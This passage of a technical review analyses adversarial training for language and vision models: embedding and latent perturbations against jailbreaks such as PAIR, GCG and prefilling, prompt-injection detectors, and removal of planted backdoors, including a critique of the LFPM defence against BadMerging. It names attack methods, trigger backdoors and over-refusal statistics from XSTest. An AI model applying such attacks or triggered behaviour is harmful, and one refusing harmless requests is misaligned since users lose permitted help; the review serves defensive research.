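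Zhang and colleagues certified BERT-tiny's output for 95 of 100 test inputs from a sentiment dataset at a budget of 0.002. No text other than the original falls within that budget. The certificates cover attackers who can alter embeddings directly, but they don't rule out that changing a single word would change the output. Zhang and colleagues state that their budgets represent continuous perturbations, not word substitutions.

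Perturbations found by an attack can be just as far from real words. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) perturbed the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B using one PGD step and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 for the whole text. They then replaced each perturbed vector with the token whose embedding had the most similar direction. This recovered the original token at every position on all six tasks, which ranged from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines. If the original tokens are also the nearest in distance, no other text of the same length is closer to the perturbed embeddings than the original, and the pre-image residual is 1.

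Such small perturbations can still lower a model's scores. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on the six tasks in turn, its average score was 55.21 on ordinary inputs and 37.47 under five attacks. Four of the attacks changed only the embeddings, three of them with the same budget of 0.1.

Larger perturbations can come closer to other tokens, but rounding them to real tokens may destroy their effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised an embedding that reliably disrupted a model's reasoning, then replaced it with the nearest real token. The attack stopped working because the rounding error was larger than it could tolerate. Adding noise or rounding repeatedly during the optimisation did not fully solve the problem. A successful embedding attack is therefore weak evidence that a similar text attack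 exists. One may still exist when rounding fails, because the nearest token is not necessarily the one with the most similar effect.

### Latent adversarial training

Searching for harmful prompts during training is slow, since every candidate needs a forward pass. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by perturbing the model's hidden states. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version to make language models refuse harmful requests.

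Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ỹ a harmful answer. For a single perturbed layer, the adversary looks for the feature perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

η\* = the η with ‖η‖ ≤ ρ that minimises L(h(g(x) + η), ỹ)

Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it refuse despite this perturbation:

minimise the average of L(h(g(x) + η\*), y)

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the adversary instead maximises the loss on the desired answer y, without aiming for any particular failure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks but much worse against others.

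Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 budget. In the refusal experiments, these are layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The adversary may change the hidden states only at the prompt's tokens, not at the answer's. The loss also pushes the model away from the harmful answer, and further training on harmless conversations helps preserve its ordinary abilities. They chose the budgets by trying several values, so these don't reflect how far a real prompt can move the hidden states.

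The table shows how often text attacks that were not used in training succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The last column gives results for refusal training combined with perturbations of both the embeddings and the four hidden layers.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR: another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
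| Prefilling: the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt: gradient-guided token swaps | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG: an added string of tokens, improved by gradient-guided swaps | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example exchanges before the request, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Training on feature perturbations therefore also helped on real text, although no one had checked whether any text could produce those perturbations. The drawbacks were small in these tests. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hidden layers and how much from the embeddings.

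The method also needs far less computation than training on text attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it on Llama-2-7B with R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts. It did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure and used over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes.

PAIR and prefilling, which don't depend on small changes to the prompt, remained the most successful attacks on the trained model. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke it with a manually written prompt that presented a harmful request as a question for a school history class.

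### What a ball around the prompt contains and leaves out

For text, a feature ball can contain points that no input produces and still miss inputs the attacker can choose. Suppose there are only three tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings of 0, 1 and 5, and the prompt is the token at 0. A ball of radius 0.3 contains infinitely many perturbed embeddings but no other token. The attacker can still switch to the token at 5, which is outside the ball. If we increase the radius to 5, the ball includes that token, but it also includes every other number from −5 to 5, and only three numbers in that range are token embeddings.

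A perturbation of the embeddings changes the vectors at existing positions but can't add new positions. An attack that adds a sentence to the prompt is therefore outside the perturbation ball at any radius.

In deeper layers, attention mixes information from different tokens, so an attacker can change a word's features by changing the text around it. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They placed each harmful request, word for word, inside a jailbreak prompt, which is a text designed to get around a model's refusals, and compared the features of the request's own tokens with and without the surrounding text. To make the changes easier to separate, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero.

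Their defence subtracts the average difference from the model's features. It often had to adjust tens to hundreds of features to be effective. Because the average difference comes from real prompts, it follows the direction in which jailbreaks move the features, whereas a ball allows equal movement in every direction.

*MIXAT* (2025) keeps the ball but moves its centre. It first rewrites the harmful request as a paraphrase that tries to persuade the model to comply, then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x, the training examples come from

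{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}

where x′ + δ means the embeddings of x′ plus a perturbation. The paraphrase provides the large change that a ball around the original prompt would miss, and the perturbation covers points near it at little cost. By default, half of the training batches use perturbed paraphrases and the other half use perturbed versions of the original requests. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on paraphrases and on perturbed requests but never combines the two.

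The next table compares these methods on Zephyr-7B, using 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven types of attack succeeded. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that tests whether a model refuses too much.

| Training | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
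| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Perturbed requests only | 47.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 45.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected well against GCG, which adds tokens chosen using the gradient, but nearly half of the paraphrases still succeeded. Training on paraphrases protected well against paraphrases but less well against GCG. Each method alone left the model vulnerable to at least one attack for about three-quarters of the requests. Combining them reduced this to 15%, which suggests that the two methods address largely different weaknesses.

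With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Three evaluations of an embedding-trained model gave "any attack" rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. MixAT's rates varied less, at 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%.

Even MixAT remained weak against GCG. Adding GCG prompts to 10% of the training batches reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the "any attack" rate to 7.5%, but increased the training time from about 2 hours to 16 because of the forward passes needed to search over tokens.

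*MIXAT* also tests latent adversarial training, with mixed results. On the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, at least one attack succeeded for 40% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT. The figure was 67.5% for a version retrained with their public code. On Zephyr-7B, attacks succeeded for 97.5% of requests against one retrained version. Another reduced this to 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that their method is hard to tune and that the choice of layers and perturbation size matters.

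### Comparisons with training on real text

Tamber and colleagues trained some text-scoring models on perturbed embeddings and others on real edited texts. They then attacked each model with token swaps and with inserted sentences. The table gives the average number of edits a swap attack needed (higher is better) and the share of inserted sentences that wrongly raised a text's score (lower is better).

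| Model and attack | No adversarial training | Trained on perturbed embeddings | Trained on this type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, token swaps | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Reranker, token swaps | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 |
| Reward model, token swaps | 93.8 | 123 | 258 |
| Retriever, inserted sentence | 31.2% | 28.2% | 10.2% |
| Reranker, inserted sentence | 21.1% | 20.1% | 0.20% |
| Reward model, inserted sentence | 2.33% | 1.99% | 0.03% |

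Training on perturbed embeddings made every swap attack harder, but for the reranker and the reward model it gave less than a fifth of the improvement from training on real swaps. It did very little against inserted sentences. When the attacker inserted the search query into an irrelevant passage, the attack succeeded slightly more often against the reranker trained on perturbed embeddings (3.29%) than against the reranker without this training (3.08%).

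A second comparison was more favourable to feature perturbations. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for an AI agent to read. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into a vector that also reflects the user's request and the surrounding text. A small classifier then decides whether to remove the sentence before the agent reads it.

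They trained the classifier in two ways. One perturbed the sentence vectors with an FGSM step from a random starting point, without checking that any sentence could produce the perturbed vectors. The other used a language model's paraphrases of the malicious sentences. They then tested both against an attacker that kept rewriting its text in response to the defended agent's behaviour.

The two methods gave almost the same trade-off between security and usefulness, although the paraphrases usually preserved somewhat more usefulness. Both could reduce the attack success rate well below the 8% achieved against the detector without adversarial training. In one set of tasks, both could stop every attack with a modest loss of usefulness.

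The detector's design may explain why unreachable perturbations worked so well. The encoder summarises a sentence in one vector, so a paraphrase that replaces every word may still produce a nearby vector. The encoder is also frozen during training, so training can't weaken perturbations with a fixed feature budget by making the features larger. Neither is true when we perturb the token embeddings of a language model and train its layers.

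### Unreachable states as a precaution

Training on states that no known text produces is easiest to justify for backdoors, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which Rando and colleagues had planted trigger phrases that make the model comply with harmful requests. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones, both with and without an adversary that perturbed four hidden layers to elicit harmful answers. The adversary had no access to the triggers. A separate model then scored each model's answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores.

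In four of the models, the average score was between −8.7 and −1.3 after ordinary preference training and between 0.0 and 2.8 with latent perturbations. In the fifth model, ordinary preference training made the backdoor stronger, while the latent version again removed it. For this to work, learning to resist the perturbations had to make the model resist the triggers too, but the perturbations did not have to match the states that the triggers produce.

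Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also bypass text and perturb its embeddings or hidden states directly, which makes every η reachable. They can also retrain the model. Sheshadri and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a model, then retrained it on two examples of the removed material. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance after standard removal methods, and still restored 59.9% after the same methods with latent perturbations.

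The main drawback of this precaution is that the model may refuse harmless requests. A large enough ball around a harmful request can also contain the features of harmless requests with similar wording, and the model then learns to refuse those too. On XSTest, MixAT reduced the share of harmless requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 98.0% to 40.0%, and the share that Qwen2.5-14B answered from 99.2% to 40.4%. MMLU scores barely changed, so a knowledge test alone would not have revealed the problem.

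It is hard to predict how much this training reduces the share of harmless requests a model answers. Three runs of the same MixAT training on Zephyr-7B, differing only in their random seed, produced models that answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of them. When every perturbation started from a paraphrase, the model answered 93.6% and was about as robust as the standard version. But a run with 90% paraphrases answered only 53.6%, so it is unclear whether perturbing the original requests causes the drop.

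Assogba and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with their own defence, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They measured usefulness by combining MMLU with tests of fluency and instruction-following. On Llama-3.1-8B, both defences made the model about equally safe, but latent adversarial training left it much less useful. On the other three models they tested, latent adversarial training achieved greater safety. However, its balance between safety and usefulness is fixed after training, whereas users can adjust the strength of the other defence at any time.

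Training on perturbed embeddings can maintain or slightly improve a model's ordinary performance. Tamber and colleagues found that it raised the retriever's average score on standard search tests from 57.0 to 58.1 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2, and left the reward model's unchanged. Liu, Yu and colleagues also saw a small gain on ordinary inputs, from 55.21 to 55.90. In these tasks, the model learns to give the same correct answer despite the perturbation. A model that learns to refuse must instead distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and perturbing only the harmful ones can make it refuse some harmless ones too.

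## A case from 2026: removing backdoors from merged models

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues published Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), a defence that removes backdoors from merged models. It explicitly uses the first-order argument twice, once to describe the feature changes that leave a model's output unchanged and once to convert a feature budget into an input budget.

### Backdoors and merged models

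A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image. It then gives the answer the attacker chose.

Model merging combines several models into one without further training. The models must share an architecture and start from the same pretrained weights θ₀. If fine-tuning on task i gives the weights θᵢ, the difference θᵢ − θ₀ is the task vector, and the merged model has the weights

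θ_m = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

The simplest method, task arithmetic, uses the same coefficient λ for every task, usually 0.3.

People often download the models they merge, so one malicious contributor can compromise the result. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary backdoors succeed less than 20% of the time after merging, because a small λ shrinks the attacker's task vector. Their attack, BadMerging, works for small and large values of λ and succeeds more than 90% of the time. It can also target a task that someone else contributed. For example, an attacker who contributes a model for CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects and animals, can make the merged model classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign.

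*LoBAM* (2024) adapts the attack for people with little computing power, who fine-tune only a small number of added weights. It amplifies the difference between a malicious model and a benign one. A better merging method offers limited protection. A BadMerging-style attack on other contributors' tasks succeeded 75.6% of the time against *SyMerge* (2024), which tunes the coefficients and one layer after merging, compared with 95.6% against task arithmetic.

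LFPM's main experiments use CLIP ViT-B/32, which turns an image into 512 features. CLIP scores a class by taking the inner product of these features with a vector computed from the class's name. Fine-tuning doesn't change these vectors, so the head is linear, h(z) = Wᵀz + b, with one column of W for each class.

### Interpolating weights and features

LFPM also relies on a different kind of linearity, which concerns changes to the weights instead of the input. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, interpolated the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. At each layer, the new model's features were close to the same interpolation of the two models' features:

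g(x; (1 − α)θᵢ + αθⱼ) ≈ (1 − α)g(x; θᵢ) + αg(x; θⱼ)

They call this cross-task linearity. They observed it in both image and text models and found that longer pretraining strengthens it, but they caution that it may not hold for arbitrary networks.

Interpolation uses both endpoints, while the linear estimate uses the slope at one of them. Suppose a feature equals θ², with θᵢ = 1 and θⱼ = 3. At the midpoint, θ = 2, the feature is 4. Interpolation predicts 5 and the slope at θᵢ predicts 3, so both are wrong by 1. At θ = 3, interpolation gives the correct value of 9, but the slope predicts 5. Zhu and colleagues show that the interpolation error is at most

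α(1 − α)β‖θⱼ − θᵢ‖² / 2

where β limits the curvature along the path between the two sets of weights. Like the Taylor remainder, this bound grows with the square of the distance. It is largest at α = 0.5.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Chencheng Zhu, 2026) reports cosines of 0.93 to 0.98 between the actual and interpolated features of merged language models. Even a cosine of 0.98 means an error of at least 20% of the features' length. But the error may be a poor guide to how well the merged model works. Removing all of the non-additive part of the features did not repair merged models that had failed.

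Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested the slope-based estimate for changes in the weights of CLIP ViT-B/32. They took a model fine-tuned on one task, added a fifth of another task's vector, and predicted the change in class scores. The average cosine between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95. For complete merges, it was between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the merging method. The cosine for complete merges rose to at least 0.96 when they used Jacobians from two points along the path, which better approximates the average Jacobian. The estimate depends heavily on where the Jacobian is computed. When they used the pretrained model's Jacobian, the cosine was only 0.12 even for a fifth of a task vector.

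### The two stages of the defence

The defender has the backdoored merged model θ_m but does not know which contributor was malicious or what the trigger looks like. LFPM trains an anti-backdoor model θ_a on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and merges it with θ_m to produce a purified model:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ_m + αθ_a

The first stage looks for inputs that affect the merged model the way triggered images might. It learns a 16-dimensional "adversarial" subspace of the 512-dimensional feature space. The correct class should be identifiable from the part of an image's features outside this subspace, but not from the part inside it.

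LFPM then learns a visual prompt P, a small set of values combined with every image to give x′ = P ⊕ x. It optimizes P to change the adversarial part of the merged model's features and to make this part similar across images, because backdoored features tend to cluster. It also optimizes P to preserve the rest of the features, as measured in the pretrained model.

The second stage trains θ_a to classify both ordinary and prompted images correctly. Instead of merging the weights at every step, it mixes the two models' features and passes the result to the head:

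L(h((1 − α)g(x″; θ_m) + αg(x″; θ_a)), y)

Here x″ = (P + ΔP) ⊕ x, where ΔP is a small change to the prompt that LFPM computes to raise this loss. Zhu and colleagues average the loss over values of α from 0.9 to 1. They also add a tenth of the gradient with respect to θ_m to each update of θ_a.

### The orthogonality lemma

Zhu and colleagues base the first stage on a lemma about an altered input x′ that leaves the purified model's output unchanged. By this lemma, the feature change Δz must be perpendicular to every column of W under a first-order approximation of g.

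With a linear head, this result requires no approximation. If the weights are the same on both sides, equal outputs mean

Wᵀg(x′) + b = Wᵀg(x) + b

and therefore WᵀΔz = 0. This is exact, however far apart x and x′ are and however sharply g curves. We need Taylor's theorem only to find the input changes that satisfy the condition. Replacing Δz with JΔx gives WᵀJΔx ≈ 0, and the approximation leaves out Wᵀr, where r is the Taylor remainder.

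The paper's proof takes a longer route and starts from a different premise:

f(x′; θ′) = f(x; θ_m)

This equation has the purified weights on one side and the backdoored weights on the other. Suppose purification raises a clean image's score for some class by 0.3. To satisfy the equation, the change from x to x′ must lower that score by 0.3, so Δz cannot be perpendicular to the class's column of W. Zhu and colleagues justify the premise by assuming the two models behave alike on clean images, but in their main experiment the models' average clean accuracy differs by about five percentage points.

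The proof also mishandles curvature. It expands f to second order in x, then replaces the curvature of f with the curvature of h, which is zero for a linear head. By the chain rule, the second derivatives of the score for class k are

∇²f_k(x) = Jᵀ∇²h_k(z)J + Σⱼ (∂h_k/∂zⱼ)∇²gⱼ(x)

For a linear head, the first term is zero and ∂h_k/∂zⱼ is the fixed weight Wⱼₖ. This leaves

∇²f_k(x) = Σⱼ Wⱼₖ∇²gⱼ(x)

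All of f's curvature in x therefore comes from g, and the linear estimate omits it. For example, if g(x) = x² and h(z) = 2z, the head h has no curvature, but f(x) = h(g(x)) = 2x² has a second derivative of 4.

For the same reason, the proof also drops the term that describes how a change in the weights alters the network's response to x. This term matters because LFPM works by changing the weights.

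These mistakes do not affect the exact result for fixed weights, but that result is not enough to identify backdoor features. The head is the same before and after purification, so a feature change perpendicular to every column of W cannot change the backdoored model's output either. A trigger must change that output. The same input therefore has to move the backdoored model's features in a direction that affects the scores, and the purified model's features in a direction that does not.

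There may also be no perpendicular directions, because the 1,000 name vectors for the ImageNet classes could span all 512 dimensions. Only Δz = 0 would then satisfy the lemma. LFPM learns its adversarial subspace from classification losses and does not require it to be perpendicular to W, so the defence can work whether or not the lemma applies.

### Converting a feature radius into a prompt radius

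The second stage is meant to make the model robust to any change Δz in the mixed features of length up to ρ. Zhu and colleagues replace this with a search over prompts, using the linear estimate Δz ≈ J_PΔP, where ΔP is the change in the prompt and J_P is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the prompt. From ‖Δz‖ ≤ ρ they conclude that ‖ΔP‖ is at most ρ/‖J_P‖, and they say the problem can be "equivalently reformulated" in terms of prompts.

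"Equivalently" is too strong. Prompt changes within this radius, like input changes within the budget ρ/‖J‖, keep the features inside the feature ball to first order but generally do not reach every point in it. ‖Δz‖ ≤ ρ does not imply the inequality, because a feature change of length ρ can require a much larger prompt change in a direction that J_P barely stretches.

The prompt search can therefore miss the most damaging feature change. To first order, the highest loss it can find is a lower bound on the highest loss in the feature ball.

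The feature perturbation was also meant to represent the error from interpolating the weights. A change to the prompt may not be able to produce that error. In addition, the same ΔP passes through both models, so the mixed features change by approximately

((1 − α)J_m + αJ_a)ΔP

where J_m and J_a are the two models' Jacobians with respect to the prompt. The radius should therefore depend on the norm of this mixture, which varies between images and changes as θ_a trains.

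The experiments avoid these problems by not using the conversion. Zhu and colleagues fix the prompt radius at 0.1 instead of calculating it from ρ and ‖J_P‖. They also run the perturbed prompts through the real network, so every feature change in training comes from an actual prompted image. (For the loss averaged over α, their pseudocode shows x′ instead of x″. This is presumably a misprint, because ΔP would otherwise have no effect.)

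In practice, LFPM is adversarial training on a learned part of the input. Its success rates don't measure how accurately J_PΔP predicts the feature change. Testing that would require comparing the two directly at a radius of 0.1. The prompts also don't necessarily produce the same features as the attacker's trigger.

### Results against BadMerging

In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues merged six models. The attacker contributed the CIFAR-100 model and targeted Cars196, a set of car photographs, so that the merged model would label any car with the trigger as a particular Acura.

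The experiments compared LFPM with four other defences. IBVS, which comes from *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), creates its own backdoor and subtracts the corresponding task vector from the merged model. SAU trains on adversarial images. SAM and PAM look for weights at which the loss stays low under small changes to the weights. Here, SAM and PAM trained on the prompted images from LFPM's first stage, so comparing them with LFPM mainly tests its second stage.

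| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Attack success on Cars196 | Predictions changed by the trigger on the other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.62% | 98.42% | 69.64% |
| IBVS | 42.85% | 64.18% | 58.53% |
| SAU | 47.00% | 63.00% | 63.93% |
| SAM | 40.55% | 10.03% | 31.21% |
| PAM | 46.72% | 4.42% | 21.99% |
| LFPM | 58.67% | 0.49% | 11.72% |

The paper gives 9.85% for LFPM in the last column, but that average includes the target task.

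LFPM reduced the attack's success rate from 98.42% to 0.49%, but average clean accuracy fell by 4.95 percentage points. Most of the loss came from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy fell from 62.16% to 45.66%, and GTSRB, a set of road signs, where it fell from 43.05% to 33.28%.

The same trigger also succeeded on 79.31% of images against the separate Cars196 model, which the attacker had not contributed, so the attack did not depend entirely on the backdoor. BadMerging optimises the trigger's pattern, so the trigger probably also works as an ordinary adversarial patch. LFPM's result may therefore come partly from general adversarial robustness.

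A larger model, ViT-L/14, provides a clearer test of backdoor removal. The trigger succeeded on only 0.38% of images against the separate Cars196 model but on 85.01% against the merged model. LFPM reduced the merged model's rate to 0.89%, while average clean accuracy fell from 64.98% to 61.93%.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether interpolation linearity held between θ_m and θ_a. It held for all values of α before the main second-stage training, but only for values from about 0.6 to 1 afterwards. They used α = 0.5 for the BadMerging results, so the defence succeeded outside the range where the approximation held.

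They also report that curvature fell from 5.47 to 0.22 during training, while the squared distance between the models grew from 0.33 to 6.85. They take this as evidence that training keeps the interpolation error small. However, they measured the curvature of the loss rather than that of the features, and they measured it only at θ_a, near the end of the path where interpolation linearity still held.

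### Other attacks and ablations

Under LoBAM, LFPM had little advantage over SAM and PAM:

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Attack success on Cars196 | Predictions changed on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.36% | 86.12% | 59.01% |
| SAM | 53.66% | 3.18% | 25.17% |
| PAM | 52.19% | 3.07% | 24.29% |
| LFPM | 54.45% | 3.84% | 26.68% |

LFPM preserved slightly more accuracy but was slightly worse on both measures of the attack. It used α = 0.8 here, within the range where interpolation linearity held in the earlier check. The closer approximation did not give LFPM a larger advantage, although the two attacks also differ in how they fine-tune the models.

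LFPM also reduced BadMerging's success rate on two other sets of tasks, from 94.85% to 2.44% on one and from 100% to 10.40% on the other, where the attack targeted CIFAR-10. The separate CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor gave the attacker's label to 10.56% of triggered images, which means little of the attack remained.

Zhu and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows how LFPM works. The attacker tries to make triggered features resemble clean features from the target class, and also trains the model to give the target label to mixtures of clean and triggered features. The attack succeeded on 99.96% of images without a defence, 18.14% with PAM and 2.38% with LFPM. LFPM reduced average clean accuracy from 62.69% to 57.09%.

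This test may have been weaker than intended. The formula for the attacker's loss adds the cosine similarity between triggered and clean features, so minimising the loss would make them less similar, not more. The attack also does not exploit the gap between the prompt search and the feature ball. A harder test would use a trigger that alters the features in a way that small prompt changes cannot reproduce.

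The ablations remove one part of LFPM at a time, again under BadMerging:

| Version | Average clean accuracy | Attack success on Cars196 | Predictions changed on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.70% | 1.13% | 14.83% |
| Without the adversarial subspace | 55.20% | 3.86% | 20.39% |
| Without the prompt perturbation ΔP | 57.25% | 1.44% | 21.13% |
| Without averaging over α and the added gradient | 61.62% | 39.93% | 37.12% |

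The paper gives 20.12% for the other tasks without ΔP, but the five individual figures average 21.13%.

Removing the perturbation ΔP raised the attack's success rate by only 0.31 percentage points. The rate under the full method varied by more than that between experiments, from 0.49% in the main experiment to 1.13% in the ablation. ΔP had a larger effect on the other tasks, which is evidence for training on damaging prompts. The experiments did not use the radius formula, so they are not evidence for it.

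The adversarial subspace improved clean accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. This does not confirm the lemma either, because the learned subspace need not be perpendicular to W. The attack became much more successful only when Zhu and colleagues removed both the averaging over α and the added gradient. They did not test the two separately, so we can't tell which matters more. Both concern the path between the two models' weights, and neither relies on a linear estimate of how the input changes the features.
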